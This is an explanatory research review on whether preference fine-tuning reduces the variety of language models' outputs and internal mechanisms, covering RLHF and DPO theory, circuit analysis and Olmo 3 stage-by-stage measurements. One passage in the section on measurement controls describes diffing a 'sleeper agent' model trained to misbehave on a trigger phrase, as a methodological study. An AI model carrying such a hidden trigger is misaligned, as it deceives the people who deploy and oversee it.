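# Does preference fine-tuning shrink the diversity of internal mechanisms a language model uses?

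## What would count as losing internal diversity

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then tune it into a usable assistant, usually relying in part on judgements about which of two answers is better. At some point in this process, the model's answers become less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked one open family of models through tuning and found that the finished assistants kept roughly a third of the semantic variety of the base model, the version before tuning.

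That finding concerns outputs and doesn't show what happened to the computation behind them. Tuning might have removed some of the routes by which the model could reach an answer, or it might have kept every route but favored one so strongly in the final choice that the others rarely affect the output. *Mechanistic homogenization* means that the mechanisms themselves were removed or narrowed, with a fall in the number or evenness of the features, circuits or activation directions the model uses.

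### What each training stage learns from

Training first produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. In that text, the same opening is followed by many different continuations, so the model predicts best when it gives each one a probability proportional to how often it occurs.

*Post-training* covers everything after that. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers supply prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability of each example, token by token. For a prompt $x$ with reference answer $y$, SFT minimises

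$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum includes only the reference answer. Because probabilities add up to one, raising the reference answer's probability takes probability away from other answers, including equally good ones. *TMS* (2026), which proposes a replacement for standard SFT, treats this as a cause of *mode collapse*, in which a model concentrates its probability on a few of many acceptable answers.

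*Preference fine-tuning* trains a language model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second network, the reward model, to people's choices between answers. The language model then generates answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Some models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each sampled answer against a known solution or a set of tests.

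In real pipelines, the name of a training stage describes how the update works but is a much weaker guide to what the data taught. The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for every stage, which makes them popular for this kind of research. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the "base" model has already gone through 100 billion tokens of midtraining that deliberately includes instruction data and written-out reasoning. In the DPO pairs for the reasoning variant, Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answer comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. This ranking relies on the assumption that the bigger model reasons better, not on human judgements. The final reinforcement learning stage mixes checkable rewards with quality scores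 from a language model acting as judge, so something close to a preference signal enters there too.

### Activations, features and circuits

For every position in the text, a transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) carries a long vector of numbers up through its layers. These numbers are its *activations*. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back:

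$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and $m^l$ is the output of its MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The vector is therefore a running sum of everything added to it so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the *residual stream* and treats it as a channel through which all layers communicate. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and add their outputs independently, so several components can push toward the same answer at once.

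After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called its *logit*. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Layers can communicate through a small part of the residual stream. *Talking Heads* traced how two language models suppress particular items in a context and found that layers write into subspaces of very few dimensions, which later layers read. The simplest case is a *feature*, a single direction in activation space that represents an interpretable concept. Researchers usually find features by training a dictionary that expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret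 Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used a crosscoder, a dictionary shared between two models, and found directions for concepts such as false information and personal questions about the model.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the usual formal version. The model is a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, the circuit is a subgraph, and a dataset of examples stands in for the task. To test a candidate, a researcher *ablates* everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with zeros, averages or values from a different prompt. If $m$ measures how far the correct answer's logit leads a wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

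$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model on that dataset.

### Five things that could shrink

Most measurements are of the *spread of outputs*, or how widely the model distributes probability over possible answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the next-token prediction from variety among finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

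The *set of features* could shrink if the tuned model no longer has a direction for some concepts that the base model represented. A feature can survive intact but go unused if no later layer reads it.

A model could also come to rely on *fewer circuits* for a task. This assumes it had more than one to begin with, and there is decent evidence that models sometimes do. Rai and colleagues built variants of four standard tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or domain but not the task itself, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list of boxes and contents had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own examples and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. Mechanisms are hard to count, though. When Rai and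 colleagues mixed arithmetic with this box-recall task, the standard method returned a single circuit with good faithfulness on both (0.92 and 0.70), although the circuits for the separate tasks were nearly useless on each other's examples. One faithful circuit may therefore contain two mechanisms, so finding one circuit before tuning and one after is weak evidence about whether a mechanism was lost.

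The *number of activation directions in use* is a coarser quantity. Researchers summarise it with effective rank, which falls when variance concentrates in a few directions. Effective rank can fall even if no direction disappears, because a large increase in variance along one direction lowers the share of all the others.

Finally, *separate models* could grow more alike. This is a property of a population of models, and it can change independently of everything described above. For example, ten models might each keep a varied set of circuits, but all have the same set.

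### How outputs and mechanisms come apart

If a base model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, the two logits differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Multiplying all the final logits by 8 widens the gap to 3.24 and raises the probability of "yes" to about 96%. Ten sampled answers will then be identical about two times in three, compared with about once in 160 before. But every activation before the multiplication is unchanged, so the model still uses the same features, circuits and directions, and dividing the logits by 8 at sampling time restores the 60/40 split.

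The same scaling can increase or decrease the differences between models. Two models that each answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time agree on 52% of draws before the scaling and 93% after it. If one of them instead answers "no" 60% of the time, agreement drops from 48% to 7%.

Conversely, a model can lose a mechanism without any change in its output, but only if its mechanisms are redundant. Suppose a model has two circuits for one task, A and B, and B writes to the residual stream only what A has not already written. Either circuit alone puts the right answer 4 logits ahead of its rival, which gives it a probability of about 98%. Deleting A leaves the output unchanged because B then supplies the same 4 logits, but the model now has one way of doing the task instead of two. The faithfulness test would also miss this loss, because A alone scores a perfect 1 in the original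 model, and a researcher who stopped after finding one faithful circuit would not find B.

Something like B exists in real models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer and made up part of the loss, even though the model had not been trained with components randomly switched off. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this partial compensation across model sizes and families, and measured a small remaining change in the logits. So a real deletion would probably still change the outputs, but far less than it changes the mechanisms that produce them.

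In one natural case, too, models' answers changed more than the internal representations behind them. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers ("probes") trained on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, the answers got worse during SFT.

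Probes also have a weakness, because the information they decode may play no part in the model's answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that a wrong answer implies lost information. Let the truth $Z$ be 0 or 1 and the two logits be 0 and $Z-2$. The model always picks the first option, even though its second logit reveals $Z$ exactly.

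The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, are indirect evidence on all five quantities. Scaling the logits by 8 takes a change to just one matrix, yet it makes the outputs collapse. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. This would change nearly every weight in the model but none of its mechanisms. The rotation would also change every feature's direction, so a feature that points in a new direction after tuning may not be doing anything new.

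### Why a base–chat comparison cannot blame the preference stage

Many studies of internal change compare a base model with a finished chat model, as Minder and colleagues did with Google's Gemma 2 2B. This is a sensible way to learn what chat training does as a whole, but the comparison combines the effects of the SFT data, the preference data, any reinforcement learning, and the chat template (the special tokens that mark whose turn it is).

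This matters because SFT can itself reduce diversity. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found that when models learn reasoning tasks by SFT, the chance of a correct first answer rises while the chance of at least one correct answer among many samples falls quickly, before any later stage begins. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can move variety up or down toward that of its target data, depending on the model and dataset. Earlier studies also disagree about which training stage reduces diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues list some that attribute the loss to DPO in storytelling, the reward step in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning.

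Checkpoints from the intermediate stages help. The panel in *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, covers seven model lineages with separate base, SFT and aligned releases, and at least four of the aligned releases were trained with DPO. But SFT and DPO checkpoints also differ in their prompts, their answers and the amount of training, so Ravulapalli and Chadha treat comparisons between them as observational. Comparisons with the base model can also mislead when an SFT checkpoint does not start from it. The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers without a reasoning trace, starts from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think. Comparing it with the base model therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT, the second of which partly restored the variety that the first had removed.

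An experiment could isolate the effect of the preference signal by starting two runs from the same SFT checkpoint. One run gets DPO on preference pairs, and the other gets the same prompts and the same amount of training without the comparison, for instance more SFT on the preferred answers alone. If both runs lose the same amount of diversity, the loss comes from training on the preferred answers rather than from the comparison. Each run needs several random seeds, since two runs of an identical recipe also differ. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two further controls, which are giving every stage the same token budget and running the same stages in a different order. Reordering helps because a stage may look destructive only as a result of what came before it.

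The measurements also need controls, because a tuned model writes different text from its base model, and different text produces different activations even in an unchanged network. Liu and colleagues therefore run the same set of 12,000 prompts and responses through every checkpoint. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues go further and test both the old and new models on both the old and new data. They were looking for features of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears, and 12% of the features that shifted most were related to the trigger behaviour. When they repeated the analysis on the same data with a model that had never learned the behaviour, the figure was 17%. Those features were cruder, mostly responding to single words, and amplifying them did not produce the behaviour, but the count alone would have wrongly suggested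 that the model had changed.

For outputs, the equivalent precaution is to sample every checkpoint with the same settings. Karouzos and colleagues did this, even though the base model's recommended temperature (the number that divides the logits before sampling) was higher than the one they used.

Laubrock's training experiment is an example of a clean manipulation, though it used SFT rather than preference fine-tuning. It compared two fine-tuning datasets that were identical except that one included 2,000 extra, correctly labelled judgements of whether news texts came from a person or an AI. Those examples improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages and inverted them on chat messages, while probe results on the texts themselves changed little.

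## Theory: what the training objectives reward

Isolating the preference stage by experiment is expensive, but one can work out on paper which model would score best on that stage's objective. In RLHF, that objective is the average score $r(x,y)$ that the reward model gives to the language model's own answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the SFT checkpoint where the stage starts:

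$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, called the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on answers that are rare under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the objective subtracts from the reward for each unit of divergence.

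### The best possible policy

To find the maximum, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

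The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this kind of training amounts to matching a fixed target distribution. If the target is narrow, better optimization produces a narrower model.

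How narrow it is follows from comparing two answers, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The odds become $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1, in favor of the higher-reward answer. With $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same gap gives odds of more than $10^{43}$ to 1. The scale of the rewards matters just as much, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

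If the two rewards are equal, the last term vanishes, and the ratio of the two answers' probabilities stays the same as in the reference model for any $\beta$. For example, if one answer was 15 times rarer than another with the same reward, it remains so after training.

The optimum can also be more even than the reference. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the better of two good answers had a reward of 1.0 against 0.75 but was initially about 6.7 times less likely. The two answers become equally likely at $\beta\approx0.13$, and the better one becomes more likely only below that value. So the formula predicts narrowing when already common answers have higher rewards, or when $\beta$ is small compared with the differences in reward, but not in every case.

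### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Rewards in RLHF come from people, and people disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the optimum does with that disagreement. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$, the best-fitting reward gap is therefore $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting that gap into the ratio formula gives

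$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Their Proposition 3.1 states the same result as $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. Starting from equal odds, the optimum gives the majority's answer these probabilities:

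| Raters who prefer it | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | above 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | above 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the optimal policy would pick one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if raters had no strong preference between them. In the 51% row, this claim is about right at $\beta = 0.01$ but wrong at $\beta = 0.1$. If raters are evenly split, it is wrong at any $\beta$, because the synonyms keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model.

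They attribute the amplification to the KL penalty, which they split into two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is large when the policy spreads its probability widely. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is large when the policy gives answers that are unlikely under the reference. Both terms share one coefficient, so loosening the tie to the reference also weakens the bonus for variety. If the entropy term gets its own coefficient $\alpha$, the optimum becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}p^{1/\alpha}$, and at $\alpha=1$ it follows the raters' actual shares, weighted by the reference. It is a little misleading to blame the penalty for lost variety, because without it the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer. The penalty is the only term in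 the objective that counteracts this, and it is weak at the usual settings.

Amplification can be useful when raters disagree because of random error, since siding heavily with the majority then removes noise. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. However, the objective can't distinguish a rater's mistake from a difference in taste.

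### DPO in theory and in practice

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as another way to reach the same optimum. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. One solves the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute for a real language model, drops out. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training gives a loss on each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

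$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

With unlimited comparisons of every pair and a model that can represent any distribution, this loss has its minimum at $\pi^*$. Under these conditions, the table above also applies to DPO.

Real training meets neither condition. Most pairs have a single label, and $-\log\sigma(u)$ keeps falling as $u$ grows. The loss on such a pair therefore has no minimum at any finite $u$, and $\beta$ sets no limit on how far apart the two answers' probabilities can move. A reward model trained on the same labels has no finite best fit either, but its scores are fixed once its training ends, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy can move. In the Olmo 3 Think pairs, the label records which model wrote the answer, so there is no divided population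 of raters for the majority formula to describe.

The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. It can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor, an effect known as likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss doesn't determine which. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) finds that when the model can't represent every distribution, the result of DPO depends on how often each pair appears, even with unlimited data. In an example with three answers, DPO lowers the expected reward, although RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theorem links a lower DPO loss to a higher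 expected reward.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines cases where the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. If the reference favours that answer 99 to 1 but 60% of raters prefer the alternative, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ still gives the rejected answer about 63% of the time. In RLHF this is the intended trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference. DPO's loss measures only improvement over the reference, so it can fall while the model still mostly gives the answer that raters rejected. For DPO, $\pi^*$ is therefore an ideal limit, and a drop in diversity measured after DPO may have causes that the formula leaves out.

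### Possible, but almost never sampled

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about diversity from the same optimum. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use a KL penalty while training one model to corrupt reasoning steps and another to catch the errors. They conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse because the regularized optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference does. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective produces mode collapse by design.

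The mathematics is sound in both cases. An exponential is always positive, so every answer that was possible under the reference remains possible. But when 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, the other appears about once in a million samples. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling a distribution multimodal only if *all* high-reward answers have high probability. That is much closer to what people mean by diversity, and guaranteeing nonzero probability does almost nothing to ensure it.

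The guarantee also holds only at the exact optimum. If a policy drops an answer with optimal probability $q$ and shares that probability among the rest in proportion, the objective falls by only $-\beta\log(1-q)$. In the 60/40 case at $\beta=0.1$, removing the minority's answer completely lowers the objective by about 0.0017 units of reward, compared with a reward gap of 0.41 between the two answers, so training has very little gradient to preserve the minority's answer.

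*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that finished models asked to choose evenly among options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts the top two logits were more than 14 apart, which means odds of over a million to one. Every option was still possible, and the models could state the right distribution when asked. The paper attributes the problem to instruction-following post-training but doesn't single out the preference stage.

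### When training overshoots the target

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Because the two rewards are equal, the optimum should preserve the base model's ratio between the numbers. Instead, across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most produced only 1, which the base model favoured, but at least one produced only 2. An optimum that preserves the base model's ratio can't explain a run that always outputs 2, so some of the collapse must have come from the training process.

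Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism. When training follows the gradient of the expected reward alone, the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of two outcomes change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Suppose one right answer has probability 0.4, another right answer has 0.2, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.4. The right-hand side is then $0.16-0.08=0.08$, and the more common answer pulls further ahead although the two are equally good. If random sampling happened to put 2 in front early in a run, the same feedback would keep it there.

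This theorem assumes no KL penalty. A penalty gives the odds a finite equilibrium, although Sinha and colleagues argue that it only opposes the pressure, which is fair when $\beta$ is tiny. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink toward zero.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the direction of the divergence instead. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ averages over the policy's own answers, so a policy that misses half of the target's probability has a divergence of only $\log 2$. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, would be infinite. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the first version's "mode-seeking" reputation comes from fitting simple shapes, such as one bell curve to a target with two peaks, and that a flexible model can match both peaks under either version. They disagree about whether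 the target is narrow or training fails to cover a broad one. The runs that settled on 2 are evidence that training also fails to cover broad targets, at least with verifiable rewards.

Some implementations don't follow the stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's usual way of estimating the KL penalty gives a biased gradient. Another common estimator, the plain log-ratio, provides no regularization on average when developers add it directly to the loss, because its gradient averages to zero. Subtracting it from the reward instead, as RLHF with PPO does, gives the correct gradient. The paper's language-model experiments used RLVR, so they don't show how much these problems matter for preference data.

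### Raters who favour typical text

None of the arguments so far requires raters to be biased. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a separate cause, which is that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a base model, which also serves as their reference, and write the reward as

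$$r(x,y)=s(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $s$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias (not the entropy coefficient above). Their version also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto e^{s(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma},\qquad\gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$$

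When $\alpha$ is positive, equally good answers no longer keep the ratio they had under the reference model. If three such answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, then $\gamma=2$ moves them to about 66%, 24% and 11%, and $\gamma=5$ to 92%, 7% and 1%. This matters most for jokes, stories and other tasks with many equally good answers, where typicality determines which ones the model favors.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Fitting the model gave $\alpha=0.57$ with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning on helpfulness. In four further preference datasets, the more likely answer was preferred 4 to 12 percentage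 points more often than chance.

This is good evidence that preferred answers tend to be more typical, but weaker evidence of bias. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful, and the fitted $\alpha$ would include that. The comparison in the four further datasets didn't hold correctness fixed, because most of them lack separate ratings for it. In one of them, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of a person. The estimate supports the direction of the effect but not its size, and 0.57 can't be put into the formula for $\gamma$ because the fit used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

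If raters do prefer conventional answers, collecting more of the same judgements won't remove that bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce it.

### What the objectives leave open

All of these results concern $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probabilities of answers. The network's weights affect the objective only through those probabilities, so two networks that assign the same probabilities get the same score, even if they compute them differently.

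For one-token answers, reaching the optimum means adding $r/\beta$ to each answer's logit, up to a shared constant. A small change in the last layers could do that and leave the rest of the network as it was. Training could also weaken the components that used to promote the minority's answers. Typicality bias is an even simpler case, because raising probabilities to the power $\gamma$ is the same as multiplying the logits by $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=8$ gives the earlier example, in which a 60/40 split became 96/4 while every activation before the logits stayed the same. For longer answers, Slocum and colleagues note that sharpening whole sequences differs from sharpening each token. To sharpen whole sequences exactly, the model would have to account for how probability is spread over possible continuations, which could require more computation than before.

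The formula for $\pi^*$ gives a reason to expect the reference model's mechanisms to survive tuning. Because the formula contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a model that matched it exactly would still have to reproduce the reference model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded answers, including rare ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a tuned model could still produce varied answers when asked for several with their probabilities, which recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing. But as the 0.0017 figure shows, the objective barely penalises a model for losing its rare answers, so it would hardly penalise the loss of the circuits that produce them either.

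The KL penalty doesn't preserve those circuits, because it compares only output probabilities. In the earlier example of two redundant circuits, deleting one left the output unchanged. The divergence from the reference would therefore be zero, and the network would lose a mechanism without changing the objective's value.

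## Output measurements: how much variety is lost and when

The training objectives act on the probabilities of answers, so their effects should appear there first. Measuring outputs shows at which stage variety falls and by how much, so researchers know which checkpoints to compare when they look inside the model.

### Counting choices and counting meanings

The most fine-grained measure is *token entropy*. At each step of an answer, the model gives every possible next token $i$ a probability $p_i$, and the entropy of that distribution is

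$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

If $n$ tokens are equally likely, $H=\log n$, so $e^H$ equals $n$. For an uneven distribution, $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty about the next one.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, average this entropy over the $N$ tokens of an answer and then exponentiate it, which gives the *branching factor*:

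$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}H_t\right)$$

Differences in $B$ compound with each token. Over three tokens, a branching factor of 12 gives $12^3=1{,}728$ effective continuations, while a branching factor of 1.2 gives $1.2^3\approx1.7$. A model has a branching factor of 1.2 if, for example, it gives one token a probability of 95.5% at every step and another token the remaining 4.5%.

The branching factor counts two wordings of the same idea as separate branches. To measure variety of meaning, researchers sample several answers to one prompt and pass each through a separate network that turns text into a vector, or *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. *Embedding distance* is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, so it is 0 when the answers are identical.

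The *Vendi score* uses the same similarities to estimate how many different answers there are. For $K$ answers, it is $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the $K\times K$ similarity matrix divided by $K$. If 16 answers form two unrelated groups of eight identical texts, the Vendi score is 2 and the embedding distance is 0.53. If 15 answers are identical and one is unrelated, the score is 1.26 and the distance is 0.125. Both measures are computed from the same similarities, so one doesn't independently confirm the other.

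### Fewer choices at each step

Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on exam questions, news writing, stories and other tasks, with 50 samples per prompt. The tuned models' branching factors were typically two to five times lower. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where tuning in some cases reduced the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

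The size of the gap between base and tuned models depends on the sampling settings. Yang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. A step where one token has more than 90% therefore counts as having only one option, even if the model gives a few percent to good alternatives. The gap nearly disappears at a temperature of 0.6 on science and mathematics questions, where the base version of Llama 3 70B has a branching factor of 1.31 and the tuned version has 1.28.

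The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models, even after a prompt of random characters. A fair comparison therefore has to match positions in the text, as Yang and colleagues did by measuring five tokens at a time. They also found that a base model's branching factor drops when a tuned model supplies a few early words of the answer, which suggests that narrow continuations were already available before tuning.

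### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Olmo 3 study gives the most detailed account of when variety of meaning falls. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 7-billion-parameter checkpoints: the base model, three successive stages each of Think and Instruct, and six "RL-Zero" models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They collected 16 answers per prompt from each checkpoint on 15 tasks, covering summaries, code, mathematics and other reasoning, instruction following, stories and contested questions of value. For the Think models, they measured only the final answers, without the reasoning before them.

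In the Think line, SFT removed 62% of the base model's embedding distance and DPO another 4%. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. The table shows the percentage of the base model's variety that remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

| Training line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
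| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so variety in that line fell from 100% in the base model to 38% after Think SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct SFT, fell to 39% after DPO, and ended at 34%. The Instruct SFT data therefore raised variety by 24 points, and DPO then lowered it by 23. It is unknown how the Instruct data would have affected the base model directly.

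DPO also removed more variety where SFT had left more. On the six tasks where the Instruct SFT checkpoint had lost less than a quarter of the base model's variety, DPO removed another 19 to 63 points. On the seven tasks where it had lost 47% or more, DPO removed 2 to 15 points. DPO sometimes increased variety, by 21 points on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K in the Instruct line and slightly on three mathematics and code tasks in the Think line.

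Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in variety in the Think line to its SFT data, about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models. The Instruct data came from more sources. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in format and content, and the two runs started from different checkpoints. A test would have to vary only the number of teachers.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce variety much, but it is weak evidence about preference fine-tuning because RL-Zero uses no preference pairs. Many of the RL-Zero models also still behaved much like the base model, which made it easy to keep the base model's variety. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, and their first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K was 50–61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think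 model.

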